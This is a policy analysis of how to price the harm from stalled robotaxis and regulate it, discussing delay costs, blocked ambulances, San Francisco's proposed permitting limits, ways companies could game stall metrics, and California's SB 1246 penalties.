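| Public employees' time | $0 ($0 to $10) | $10 ($0 to $100) | $230 ($100 to $1,000) |
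| Total | About $10 ($1 to $70) | About $340 ($70 to $1,900) | About $17,000 ($900 to $1.35 million) |

In the typical case, the low figure for delay assumes that many drivers can squeeze past, and the high figure adds a full bus and the people waiting for it. The low end of each total is the sum of all the low figures, and the high end is the sum of all the high ones, so a real stall will seldom reach either end.

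The $17,000 figure for the severe stall is an average that doesn't match the harm from any actual stall. A stall costs about $3,000 if the patient has a broken wrist and about $1.3 million if the patient is in cardiac arrest. Still, a company that paid $17,000 each time would face roughly the right incentive over many such stalls.

The location of a stop can change its total cost as much as its duration does. The typical stall would cost about $1,000 on the street that an ambulance uses every hour, and about $8,200 if it blocked a congested freeway lane.

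### The weakest inputs

The chance that a stalled car blocks an emergency crew is the least certain number. It is based on one ambulance on one very unusual day. City records missed some incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, so the true chance may be higher. On an ordinary day it may be lower, because there would be fewer emergency calls and more ways around a stalled car. San Francisco can't refine the estimate on its own because Waymo claims confidentiality for the times and places of its stops.

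The survival estimates are firmer for short delays than for long ones. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, an analysis of 4,278 cases in Taipei, also found a 7 percent loss per minute but excluded responses of 15 minutes or more, so applying that rate to a 40-minute delay is a guess. Another crew may also reach the patient first. The 2026 paper on first medical contact even found that patients who waited longer were more likely to regain a heartbeat, perhaps because they differed from the others in ways that helped them. Such differences can easily distort a per-minute figure, so that result isn't a reason to think delay is harmless.

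The crash risk on city streets is nearly as uncertain, and the low and high estimates of its cost in a typical stall differ by about $500. Using California's value of time instead of the federal one would change the total by about $55. A regulator who wants a better estimate should therefore put much more effort into counting secondary crashes, blocked crews and the people held up than into refining the value of an hour.

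### What a stalled human-driven car costs

Cars with human drivers break down too, and a bus rider stuck behind one loses the same 13 minutes as a rider stuck behind a robotaxi. The fair measure of a robotaxi's harm is therefore how much more harm it does than human drivers would have done over the same distance.

Goodall's data include 5,882 disabled vehicles on Interstate 66 in one year, nearly all of which would have had human drivers. Half were gone within 18 minutes. An 18-minute blockage of the city street in the example would cost other people about $900, compared with $340 for the ten-minute robotaxi stall. But a driver can often steer or push a failing car to the curb. If that clears the lane in five minutes, the cost falls to about $110. A driver may also wave others past or tell an ambulance crew that the car will roll in neutral, although a driver standing in the road can get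 hit.

There is no strong reason to think that one stalled robotaxi does more harm than one stalled human-driven car. Total harm also depends on how often each blocks a lane, and nobody has good figures for human drivers. As an invented example, suppose that in 100,000 miles robotaxis block a lane 10 times, doing $340 of harm each time, and human drivers block one 3 times, doing $900 of harm each time. Over that distance the robotaxis do $3,400 of harm, but only $700 more than the drivers they replace. If human drivers usually clear the lane in five minutes, the difference rises to about $3,100.

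Human drivers also block lanes when they double-park, and leaving that out would make robotaxis look worse than they are. In a blackout, human drivers also slow down at dark signals, so only the extra delay that robotaxis cause counts against them. San Francisco's transportation agency acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the outage.

Robotaxis differ most from human drivers in how many can stall at once. Ordinary cars mostly break down independently, so other drivers can usually take the next street. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. When stalled cars block neighboring streets too, a three-minute detour can become a 40-minute wait, and an ambulance may have no other route. Pricing each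 stall as if it were the only one would then underestimate the total harm.

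## Building a safety measure that includes stalls

After putting a value on the harm from a stall, a regulator still has to decide how to score a fleet. A good score should improve when a company reduces the harm its stalls do, but not when it makes its cars take unjustified risks or keeps stalls out of the count.

### What each measure would reward

| Measure | How a company could honestly improve it | What it leaves out |
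|---|---|---|
| Stalls per million miles | Prevent stalls of any length | How long each one lasts |
| Lane-minutes blocked per million miles | Prevent stalls, end them sooner and wait outside traffic lanes | Who is stuck behind the car |
| Conflicts with emergency crews per million miles | Keep clear of fire stations, emergency scenes and approaching ambulances | Delay to everyone else |
| Average time to clear a stall | Employ more remote assistants and roadside staff | How many stalls there are |
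| Total cost of crashes and stalls | Reduce whichever harm is cheapest to reduce | Who suffers the harm |

The average time to clear a stall can rise even when a fleet improves. Suppose a fleet has 90 stalls of one minute and 10 of twenty minutes, for an average of 2.9 minutes. If better software eliminates all the one-minute stalls, the average rises to 20 minutes, although total blocked lane-minutes fall from 290 to 200.

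Measuring stalls in lane-minutes gives long ones too little weight. When nobody can get past, total delay grows with the square of a stall's length. One twenty-minute stall therefore delays people about twenty times as much as twenty separate one-minute stalls, even though both block a lane for twenty minutes in total.

No standards body appears to have adopted a measure of traffic disruption. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft engineering standard, IEEE P3474, that would use typical traffic situations to test whether automated vehicles behave as people expect. Such tests could identify a car that hesitates strangely at a junction, but wouldn't measure how long it blocked the street. In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that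 such scenes are rare edge cases, but it set no threshold for the number of blocked ambulances.

### San Francisco's permitting framework

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transport planning agency, has proposed separate numerical limits on crashes and stops. Its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) has five stages, from testing with a safety driver to driverless service across the city. A company moves up a stage after driving a minimum distance within these limits, and the limits on stops get stricter as it advances.

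To enter the last stage, a company would need at least five million driverless miles. Per million miles, it would need fewer than:

- 0.75 injuries
- 125 unplanned stops of over two minutes
- 13 unplanned stops of over fifteen minutes
- 2 obstructions of emergency crews
- 2 manual retrievals

The framework counts a stop if the car stays in a travel lane when traffic should be flowing, whether or not the car needs help. It would therefore include the six-minute wait behind a delivery van, which California's current reports omit. Companies would also report each stop's length in seconds, so the city could calculate lane-minutes.

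SFCTA describes its limits as placeholders. The crash limits are national rates for human drivers, but the limits on stops correspond to round numbers of events, such as about ten a day. Without a comparable rate for human drivers, it is hard to tell whether a limit of 125 stops per million miles is strict.

The agency tested the framework on a simulated company called Omicron. Omicron briefly exceeded the crash limits in 2025 but could have entered the last stage that October if it had reduced its two-minute stops sooner. Instead, it had to wait until April 2027. The agency chose the simulated stall rates, so the test shows how the rules would work, not whether real companies would pass.

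Stalls are common enough to measure early. In its first driverless quarter, Omicron drove 309,000 miles and had one crash that damaged property. That put it over the limit for such crashes, but a single crash is very weak evidence about the true crash rate. Omicron also had 63 stops of over two minutes, enough to estimate the rate of such stops to within about 25 percent.

SFCTA treats unplanned stops as a possible early warning of poor safety. That makes sense if weak software causes both stalls and crashes. But if a company reduces crashes by making its cars stop too readily, it could have a high stall rate and a low crash rate. A regulator should check that stalls and crashes rise and fall together before using one to predict the other.

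### Koopman's argument

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a lower crash rate isn't enough to make robotaxis acceptable. He says that "fewer crashes" is no answer to people harmed in other ways, such as by blocked fire trucks, and asks companies to show improvement on more than injury statistics. In a presentation to SFCTA's board, Koopman (2023) had already listed congestion and blocked emergency responders among the problems robotaxis cause the public, and acknowledged that safety might mean lower reliability in the near term.

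In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen trace part of the problem to definitions. ISO 26262, an international standard for safety in cars' electronic systems, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, so a stall that only delays a bus doesn't count as harm. They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, and would count burdens on other road users as losses. One constraint would typically be that the car causes less harm than human drivers do. Another might require a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire truck approaches with its siren on, even if its software detects no risk of a collision.

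In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use invented cases to show what a single total can hide. In one, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also want developers to assess what could happen after a car stops in a traffic lane, such as a train hitting it or an ambulance arriving late.

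This is a good argument against relying on one number, but a regulator can't use it to decide where to set the limits. A commenter on Koopman's post raised another difficulty, saying that critics count every robotaxi mistake but treat the human drivers robotaxis replace as if they caused no disruption.

### A rate or a total, an average or a worst day

Rates allow a fair comparison between large and small fleets. But people on the street experience the total, which can rise while the rate falls. Omicron's rate of two-minute stops fell from about 204 per million miles in its first driverless quarter to about 100 by the end of the simulation, but the monthly number rose from a couple of dozen to about 400 because it was driving far more. SFCTA's framework also caps fleet size at every stage, which limits the total indirectly.

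A city should therefore publish both figures. It could use the rate to compare companies and the total to decide how many robotaxis its streets can handle. Judging companies by the total would reward them for driving less, even when their cars were safer than the human drivers they replaced.

A quarterly average can also hide bad days. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 52 million a quarter, so SFCTA's final limit would allow it 6,500 two-minute stops a quarter. If the fleet made half that number on ordinary days, it could add all 1,593 stops from the San Francisco blackout and still be well under the limit.

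Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could stall hundreds of robotaxis at once. Koopman and Widen add that a faulty software update could affect hundreds of cars at once. A worst-case measure could record the most cars stalled at the same time within half a mile of each other, or the lane-minutes blocked on the worst day of the year. Both figures would depend heavily on whether a disaster happened that year, so they would be a poor way to rank companies. A regulator could supplement them with a drill in which a company simulates losing remote assistance across the whole city.

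### Two invented fleets

Suppose two fleets each drive 10 million miles in the same city. The cautious fleet has 6 crashes, each injuring one person, and 4,000 stalls. The bold fleet has 9 such crashes and 500 stalls. Each stall blocks a lane for ten minutes. At the prices used earlier, a stall costs other people $340 and an injury crash costs $329,500.

| Measure | Cautious fleet | Bold fleet | Result |
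|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.6 | 0.9 | Cautious fleet ranks first |
| Stalls per million miles | 400 | 50 | Bold fleet ranks first |
| Lane-minutes blocked per million miles | 4,000 | 500 | Bold fleet ranks first |
| Total cost of crashes and stalls | $3.34 million | $3.14 million | Bold fleet ranks first |
| SFCTA's limits of 0.75 injuries and 125 two-minute stops per million miles | Too many stops | Too many injuries | Neither passes |

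The ranking by total cost is sensitive to the cost assigned to each stall. The bold fleet ranks first only if a stall costs more than about $282, and the earlier estimate for a typical stall ranged from $70 to $1,900. Delay accounts for $220 of the $340 used here. If the regulator left delay out, the totals would be $2.46 million for the cautious fleet and $3.03 million for the bold one, reversing the ranking.

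The crash-only ranking is also flawed if, like Waymo's own comparison, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi. At the earlier guess of one further crash per 1,000 stalls, the cautious fleet's extra 3,500 stalls would lead to three or four crashes among other vehicles, about one of which would injure somebody. The actual difference between the fleets would then be about two injuries instead of three.

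### Whether to add crashes and stalls together

The bold fleet has the lower total cost because thousands of short delays outweigh the extra injuries. By the same arithmetic, if an hour is valued at $21.80 and a life at $14.2 million, one death costs as much as delaying 9.8 million people by four minutes each. Many people would reject that exchange however many people were delayed, because no delayed person loses anything comparable to a life.

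Koopman and Widen add two objections. The law judges particular conduct, so saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse killing someone through negligence. The total can also improve because risk moves onto a vulnerable group, for example if bolder driving saves motorists time but injures more pedestrians.

Supporters of a total can reply that the regulator is choosing between risks before anyone knows who will die. One death among 9.8 million people is a risk of about 1 in 9.8 million for each of them, roughly the risk of driving eight miles at the national death rate in SFCTA's framework. Someone who takes a route eight miles longer to save four minutes accepts about the same trade. But that driver takes the risk for their own benefit, while a pedestrian hit by a less cautious robotaxi may not have benefited from the time it saved. The reply is therefore strongest when the same people share the risk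 and the time saved.

Separate limits also involve trade-offs, some of them odd. A fleet with 0.1 injuries and 130 two-minute stops per million miles would fail SFCTA's test, while one with 0.74 injuries and 124 stops would pass, despite injuring about seven times as many people. Small harms could also add up to a large one while each stayed under its own limit, which is a reason to calculate a total. According to Koopman and Widen, the autonomous vehicle safety standard UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks.

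A regulator can use both methods. Firm limits on deaths, injuries and blocked emergency crews would stop a company from offsetting these harms with shorter queues. The regulator could then use the total cost to compare the overall harm done by fleets that met those limits. Publishing the crash and stall figures behind the total would let people who value delay differently rank the fleets themselves.

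### A score that rewarded stopping

Robotics researchers have already had to deal with a combined score that made stopping pay. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard for driving software. Its score used to be the percentage of a route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrank with every collision or traffic violation. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the expected score, which can be written as

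100 × x × I^(Lx),

where x is the fraction of the route completed, L is its length in kilometers, and I is the factor by which an average kilometer's mistakes multiply the score.

For their software, I was 0.43 and L was about 10.3. Completing the route would score about 0.02 out of 100, while stopping after 1.18 kilometers would score about 4.2. They therefore programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometers. On validation routes, the software scored 1.08 when it kept driving and 3.73 when it stopped after about a kilometer, although its driving was no better.

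Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed penalizing the frequency of mistakes instead of their accumulated number, and *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted this version for long routes. The leaderboard now uses a different penalty factor, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026):

1 / (1 + the weighted sum of mistakes).

If mistakes happen at a steady rate, driving farther now always raises the score.

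The weights in such a formula can hide important judgments. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the new formula with a weight of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.4 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. Five failures to yield therefore count as much as hitting two pedestrians. A regulator that publishes a combined score should also publish and explain its weights.

### How companies could game the measures

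#### Creeping forward to restart the clock

A car could avoid reaching a two-minute threshold by moving half a meter after 1 minute and 55 seconds, which wouldn't help the bus behind it. Any fixed threshold has this problem, including the one *PaaS* (2023) describes in CARLA, which ends a car's run after it has been blocked for 180 seconds.

The regulator could treat a stop as continuing until the car had traveled 30 meters or left the traffic lane. It could also look at how long stops last. If 300 stops ended in the ten seconds before the two-minute mark and only 20 in the ten seconds after it, the company would probably be trying to keep stops under two minutes. It might be doing so honestly, by telling its staff to answer within that time, and the distance rule would show whether the cars had really left.

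In 2023 SFMTA proposed counting stops from 30 seconds, which would leave less room for creeping. Counting every blocked lane-minute would leave almost none.

#### Approving unsafe moves

Remote assistants under pressure to clear stalls might approve moves they hadn't checked. The company would need to save what each assistant saw and answered, so that independent reviewers could examine a random sample. If they found no unsafe approvals in a sample of 300, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. They should also check additional approvals from the last few seconds before a reporting limit. The company could also mix in test scenes where the right answer is to wait.

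Reviewing every remote approval would be impractical. IIHS found that even reading every crash narrative would become unsustainable as fleets grew, and remote approvals are far more common than crashes. Companies also use remote staff in different ways, so reviewers would need a common definition of an unsafe approval. In March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff.

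#### Avoiding hard streets

Suppose company A has 50 stalls per million miles on easy streets and 500 on hard ones, and does 90 percent of its driving on easy streets. Its overall rate is 95. Company B has 40 and 400 but splits its driving equally, so its overall rate is 220. Company B stalls less often on both kinds of street, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because it does more of its driving on hard streets.

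Comparing stalls on similar streets at similar hours would fix this. SFCTA's proposed report would list mileage only by city and month, so it would need more detail. Companies that stay off hard streets aren't always gaming the measure, because SFCTA's own framework keeps new driverless fleets in quieter areas until they have shown they can manage.

#### Relabeling stops

A company could record a stall as a passenger pickup, a traffic jam or a pause for an emergency vehicle. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported no pickups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb, but SFMTA said Cruise and Waymo seemed to stop in travel lanes for passengers as a rule. SFMTA suspected that the definition needed revising, so Cruise's zero doesn't prove dishonesty.

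To make relabeling harder, the regulator could require companies to record every long stop in a traffic lane, including stops they consider exempt. Auditors could then check a sample of the exemptions against video. SFMTA also wanted a separate record for each car, which would prevent a company from reporting five stalled cars as one incident.

### Checking reports against the city's own records

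Cities have evidence that companies don't control, including 9-1-1 calls, bus locations and Fire Department reports. A Forbes reporter obtained Fire Department reports on more than 60 incidents involving Cruise or Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* By 2023 San Francisco also had cameras on 920 transit vehicles that saved video after events such as abrupt braking. SFMTA cited the cameras in response to companies' complaints that stops would be hard to record, but the cameras could also capture some of the stalls that hold up buses.

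A city can use these records to estimate how many stalls a company has left out. Suppose the city independently records 50 stalls and finds 40 of them in the company's report. The report then seems to include about 80 percent of stalls, so if it lists 400, the true number is about 500. This estimate will be too low if conspicuous stalls, such as one that blocks a bus at noon, are more likely to appear in both records than stalls on a side street at 3 am.

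City records can also be wrong. After one emergency in San Francisco, the Fire Department and Cruise disagreed about whether two stalled cars had delayed an ambulance. Cruise argued that the ambulance could have used the next lane, as other cars had. An auditor needs both the company's video and the crew's account to settle such a dispute. Stanford CIS says local officials are often among the best informed people in this field and the least empowered. In California, they can't make these comparisons if the times and places in companies' reports stay confidential.

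## Choosing rules that make stalling costly

Once a regulator can count stalls and price them, it can choose rules that give companies a reason to prevent them. California adopted several relevant rules in 2026, but no official appears to have used any of them against a stall yet.

### The powers California already has

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington. The notice carries no fine, so it has little effect on the company unless the Department of Motor Vehicles acts on many of them.

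The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the notices as a response to moving violations. An officer could arguably issue one for a stall that blocks traffic, but the company would probably invoke the Vehicle Code's safety exception. If officers mostly write notices for cars that run red lights, the notices will slightly raise the penalty for moving (a in the model) and leave the penalty for stopping (b) unchanged.

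Parking tickets carry fines. Most of Waymo's tickets in Austin came from the same parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). The fines were probably too small to make Waymo change the habit after the first few tickets.

The DMV's rules also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. During the blackout, a San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes. A San Francisco Fire Department spokesman told ABC7 San Francisco that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with Waymos that noticed the siren and stopped. Even an agent who answers quickly can help in that situation only by getting the car to back up or pull aside.

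Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. Companies must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes and keep others out. A company loses fares from the closure and risks permit restrictions if it disobeys. This should work well for cars that haven't arrived yet, but a stalled car can't leave. A company could also endanger firefighters on foot by hurrying its cars past them to comply, so officials shouldn't punish a company whose car waited for a person to get out of the way.

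The DMV's strongest new power is to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather. Its only known use so far is the freeway ban, which the DMV imposed after cars moved dangerously. A limit on service can cost a company far more than a fine, but the company can't predict what each stall will cost because it doesn't know how many would trigger a limit. The DMV can revoke a permit over an unreasonable risk of injury or an imminent hazard, among other grounds, but a stall that only delays a bus fits neither description well.

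### How large a charge should be

In the van example, the company pays for the whole $200,000 crash but only $10 of the $200 stall, so its threshold for stopping is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. A charge for stalling would raise that threshold.

| Charge per stall | Company's total cost per stall | Crash risk above which the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $190 | $200 | 1 in 1,000 |
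| $2,000 | $2,010 | About 1 in 100 |
| $10,000 | $10,010 | About 1 in 20 |

The right charge is $190, the part of the harm that the company doesn't already bear. If the charge were $2,000, a car facing a 1 in 200 risk would pass the van, doing an expected $1,000 of harm to avoid a $200 stall. The main danger of penalizing stalls is that a regulator who wanted to look tough could easily set the charge too high and make the cars more dangerous than they were before.

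The $190 charge is right only if the company also pays in full for crashes. If it paid for half of the crash harm, the same charge would make its cars twice as bold as they should be, and if it paid double, they would still be twice as cautious as they should be. A regulator could offset excessive crash penalties with a higher charge for stalls, but nobody knows precisely enough how excessive the penalties are. A regulator who is unsure should start with a low charge, because one that is too low wastes people's time, while one that is too high can lead to injuries.

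A charge also can't make a car's software better at distinguishing necessary stops from unnecessary ones. Waymo's school bus violations came from software meant to keep its cars from blocking buses, and a charge would give companies more reason to write such software. The regulator should therefore exempt stops that the law requires and check for new violations after the charge begins.

Some stalls happen because the software can't find a way forward. If the car estimates the crash risk at 1 in 100, a $190 charge won't make it go, but paying the charge gives the company a reason to improve the software. Suppose the company has 10,000 such stalls a year, and a $600,000 project would prevent half of them. The charge raises the company's savings from the project from $50,000 to $1 million, which makes the project worth doing.

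### California's penalty for blocking emergency crews

California has created a penalty of up to $10,000 for some serious stalls, though that amount is far too high for an ordinary one. Senate Bill 1246 became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue companies, and any penalty will go to the city or county that sued. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the penalty applies when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

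The maximum penalty is close to the expected harm. By the earlier estimates, delaying an ambulance for 30 minutes does about $12,600 of harm on average if 1 patient in 100 is in cardiac arrest. The 30-minute limit is harder to justify because survival falls fastest at the start. A ten-minute delay does about $7,300 of harm, but the company pays no penalty for it.

The law might not cover one of the incidents used to argue for it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes a driverless car that got stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, so a company could argue that the delay wasn't *more* than 30 minutes.

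A sudden penalty at 30 minutes could also encourage a risky move just before then. Suppose a car has blocked an ambulance and a line of traffic for 28 minutes, and a remote assistant could free it with a maneuver that might cause a crash. Two more minutes of waiting would do about $500 of harm, half to the patient and half to the people in the queue. If a crash would cost $200,000, the maneuver is worth a crash risk of up to 1 in 400. A company that expected to pay a $10,000 penalty at 30 minutes would accept a risk of 1 in 20.

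In practice, most companies will expect to pay less, because a city has to sue first and may spend more on lawyers than it recovers. A penalty that began within a few minutes and rose steadily would still be better, because it would cover the delays that matter most to patients and no single minute would cost a company $10,000.

### Charging by the minute or recovering the city's costs

A charge per blocked minute would also make the company pay for delays that don't involve emergency crews, whatever the reason for the stall. But a flat rate would be wrong for most stalls, because long ones do more harm per minute than short ones. On the busy street in the earlier example, the first minute costs other people about $2, the tenth about $42 and the twentieth about $85. At a flat $22 a minute, a company would pay twice the harm of a five-minute stall but half the harm of a twenty-minute one.

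A charge that rises with the length of a stall would give companies the most reason to prevent long ones. But a twenty-minute stall on a quiet street might delay almost nobody, so the rate should depend on the street and the time of day. The charge would also rely on honest reports, which the city would have to check.

San Francisco has considered charging for its own costs instead. In July 2026, Supervisor Connie Chan told ABC7 San Francisco that she wanted a cost recovery fee for driverless cars that impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. The city attorney was then drafting the legislation. The Fire Department had 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless cars.

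In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argues for cost recovery on behalf of California's cities. Companies haven't had to send anyone to the scene of an obstruction, so local crews may have to deal with it, and Conklin argues that taxpayers shouldn't pay for that. The principle is fair, but a fee to recover the cities' costs would be too small to prevent many stalls, though also too small to push cars into danger. Public employees' time makes up about $10 of the $340 cost of a typical stall and $230 of the $17,000 cost of the severe one. The fee would leave out nearly all of the harm to bus riders, drivers and patients.

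Smith and Wansley discuss broader charges, including congestion pricing and a tax on miles driven. These would make companies pay for using crowded streets, but they would pay as much per mile for a car that never stalls as for one that often does. Smith and Wansley also warn against charges that push riders toward other kinds of travel for no good reason. If a city charges robotaxis for blocking lanes but doesn't charge double-parked taxis, some riders may switch to taxis that block lanes just as often. The city could avoid this by applying the charge to every commercial fleet, including taxis and delivery vans.

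### A stricter definition of a safe stop

A regulator could stop accepting some stalls as a way to end a trip, instead of charging for them. Smith's proposed minimum standard for the minimal risk condition would exclude pausing in a live lane where a human would keep going. A system that can do no better than pause there would arguably count as level 3, so its developer would have to improve it before running it without a driver.

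The developer would pay for the engineering. The standard would target cars that could reach a parking space but stop in the lane anyway, as may have happened in Wuhan. It wouldn't put a price on delay, and it wouldn't help much when the car can't find a safe way out of the lane.

A standard that counted every stop in a lane as a violation could be dangerous. A car with a failing sensor might cross two lanes of traffic to reach the shoulder, and a car that had hit someone might pull over with the person underneath, as a Cruise car did. The standard should therefore require a car to leave the lane only if it can do so safely. A car with a broken driveshaft could still make a controlled stop, which California's rules already allow for separately, and the company would report it as a failure to reach a safe place.

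Changing the SAE definition wouldn't be enough, because it is an engineering standard, not a law. Regulators would also have to write the stricter version into their permit rules.

### Enough remote staff for a bad day

To prevent shortages of remote help, SB 1246 requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That seems to mean data links, but Waymo's delays during the blackout came from slow answers. A company with excellent links but too few assistants would still have cars waiting for help.

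An earlier draft of the bill required one remote worker for every three cars. Amendments in May relaxed this to one for every five and gave roadside technicians 20 minutes to arrive instead of 10, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The official summary of the final law mentions neither the one-to-five ratio nor the 20-minute limit. It requires companies to dispatch technicians immediately and the DMV to set reasonable arrival times by July 2028.

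Dropping the ratio was sensible. At one assistant for every five cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people, compared with the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty in February 2026. A company would have to hire them even if its cars rarely needed help, so it would gain less from improving the software. A limit on waiting times would be better, for example a rule that companies must answer 95 percent of requests for help within 30 seconds, including on the busiest day of the year. The main risk is that assistants would approve unsafe moves to meet the deadline, so the regulator would also need to audit their answers.

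#### Planning for emergencies

Extra staff may not be enough in a disaster. Smith says that he and Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overloaded assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by driverless cars. They want both local officials and developers to take part.

Developers had a year's warning before the San Francisco blackout, as Smith (2026) points out in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. In December 2024 a federal advisory committee cautioned that driverless cars might fail to cross intersections with broken signals, and might stop in dangerous places if an outage slowed contact with remote staff. Smith adds that the blackout affected only part of one city, and that an earthquake or regional power failure would be far worse.

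California now requires each company to submit a safety case, a document with evidence that its cars are safe. The DMV has wide discretion over whether to accept it, and could refuse to approve a company that has no credible plan for a citywide outage. The company would pay for the planning and the extra staff. A written plan may not work in practice, so the DMV should also ask for drills.

Smith and Wansley also want robotaxi companies to eventually be able to meet demand for transport in an emergency. This could conflict with preventing stalls. Parking the fleet during a flood would keep the streets clear, but it would strand people who had given up their cars and needed to evacuate. The problem is small while most households own a car, but it will grow if robotaxis replace private cars.

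### Tying growth to stall rates

A regulator could also let a company expand only if its cars rarely stall, as San Francisco's transport planners have proposed. California doesn't do this yet. In August 2026 the state's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that Waymos might block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout.

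The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could consider only whether the company's updated passenger safety plan met the requirements. Staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, but they ruled the transit agency's objections out of scope. The Commission leaves road safety to the DMV, which had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout. So neither agency's approval depended on how often the cars stalled during the blackout.

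Linking growth to stalls would give companies a strong incentive to prevent them, possibly too strong. Suppose a company is 100 stalls over its limit, and failing to meet the limit would delay an expansion worth $5 million. Preventing each stall is worth $50,000 to the company. If a crash costs it $200,000, it would gain by accepting any crash risk below 1 in 4 to prevent a stall. San Francisco's proposal reduces this danger by limiting crashes too. A regulator could reduce it further by letting fleets grow a little faster or slower as the stall rate changes, so that permission to expand doesn't depend on a single stall.

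### Federal, local and foreign rules

In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill apparently isn't meant to address stalls that delay only ordinary traffic.

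Another federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, could make some stalls harder to clear. Smith says it could prevent states from requiring manual controls in driverless cars. Firefighters would then have to rely on remote staff to move a stalled car, but bulky gloves make phones hard to use and noise at the scene can drown out the car's speakers. Under SB 1246, remote staff must be able to put a commercial car without manual controls in neutral, move it as an emergency official directs or switch it off.

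Federal law can also override state rules. Covington suggests that some of California's design requirements, such as a two-way voice link for emergency crews, may intrude on the federal road safety regulator's authority. Rules about how quickly a company answers or retrieves a car seem less vulnerable to this challenge, because they concern the company's operations and not the vehicle's design.

Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will need a license and an emergency response plan. San Diego's city council called for more safeguards in September 2026, as Trevellyan reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). But California's cities have little power to impose safeguards themselves, since the Commission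 has refused to let them veto robotaxi service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and lets the government fine companies that break its rules. It also requires the cars to drive legally, and British law forbids drivers to cause an unnecessary obstruction. The government could therefore treat repeated stalls as a failure to meet the Act's standard, without showing that anyone was hurt.

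UN rules have been more permissive about stops in traffic lanes. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its original version had the car slow to a stop in its lane if the driver didn't take over. That may have been the safest option for a system that couldn't change lanes, but it would be a poor model for robotaxis on city streets.

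### The industry's objections

Waymo told the Commission in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules needed to address. It pointed to its fixes and its round-the-clock team of incident managers. The speed of the fixes suggests that companies will prevent some stalls without a new rule. But Waymo made them only after its cars had blocked streets, despite the advisory committee's warning.

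Smith and Wansley answer another objection, that regulators should wait until they know more. They argue that rules are easier to introduce while there are few robotaxi companies, since new requirements become politically harder to impose as a service grows more popular. A regulator can also limit the damage from acting too soon by starting with a low charge and revising it each year.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization and impose rigid mandates* criticized the bill's early staffing ratio and ten-minute response time, and argued that the bill would upset rules the DMV had spent a year developing. The criticism of the ratio was right, but it applies less to a charge for stalls, because each company could decide whether to spend on software, remote staff or retrieval crews.

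Such a charge would also be modest. A fleet that exactly met San Francisco's proposed limit of 125 stops of over two minutes per million miles, and paid $340 for each, would pay about 4 cents a mile. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per ride, so the charge would add roughly 43 cents to a fare. A company whose cars stalled ten times as often would have to add over $4, which would give it a strong reason to improve them.

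Waymo also argues that local control would create a patchwork of rules. This is a good reason not to let each city write its own driving requirements, since a car can cross several cities in one trip. A charge is less of a problem if the state sets the rates and cities collect the money, because the company can use the same software everywhere.

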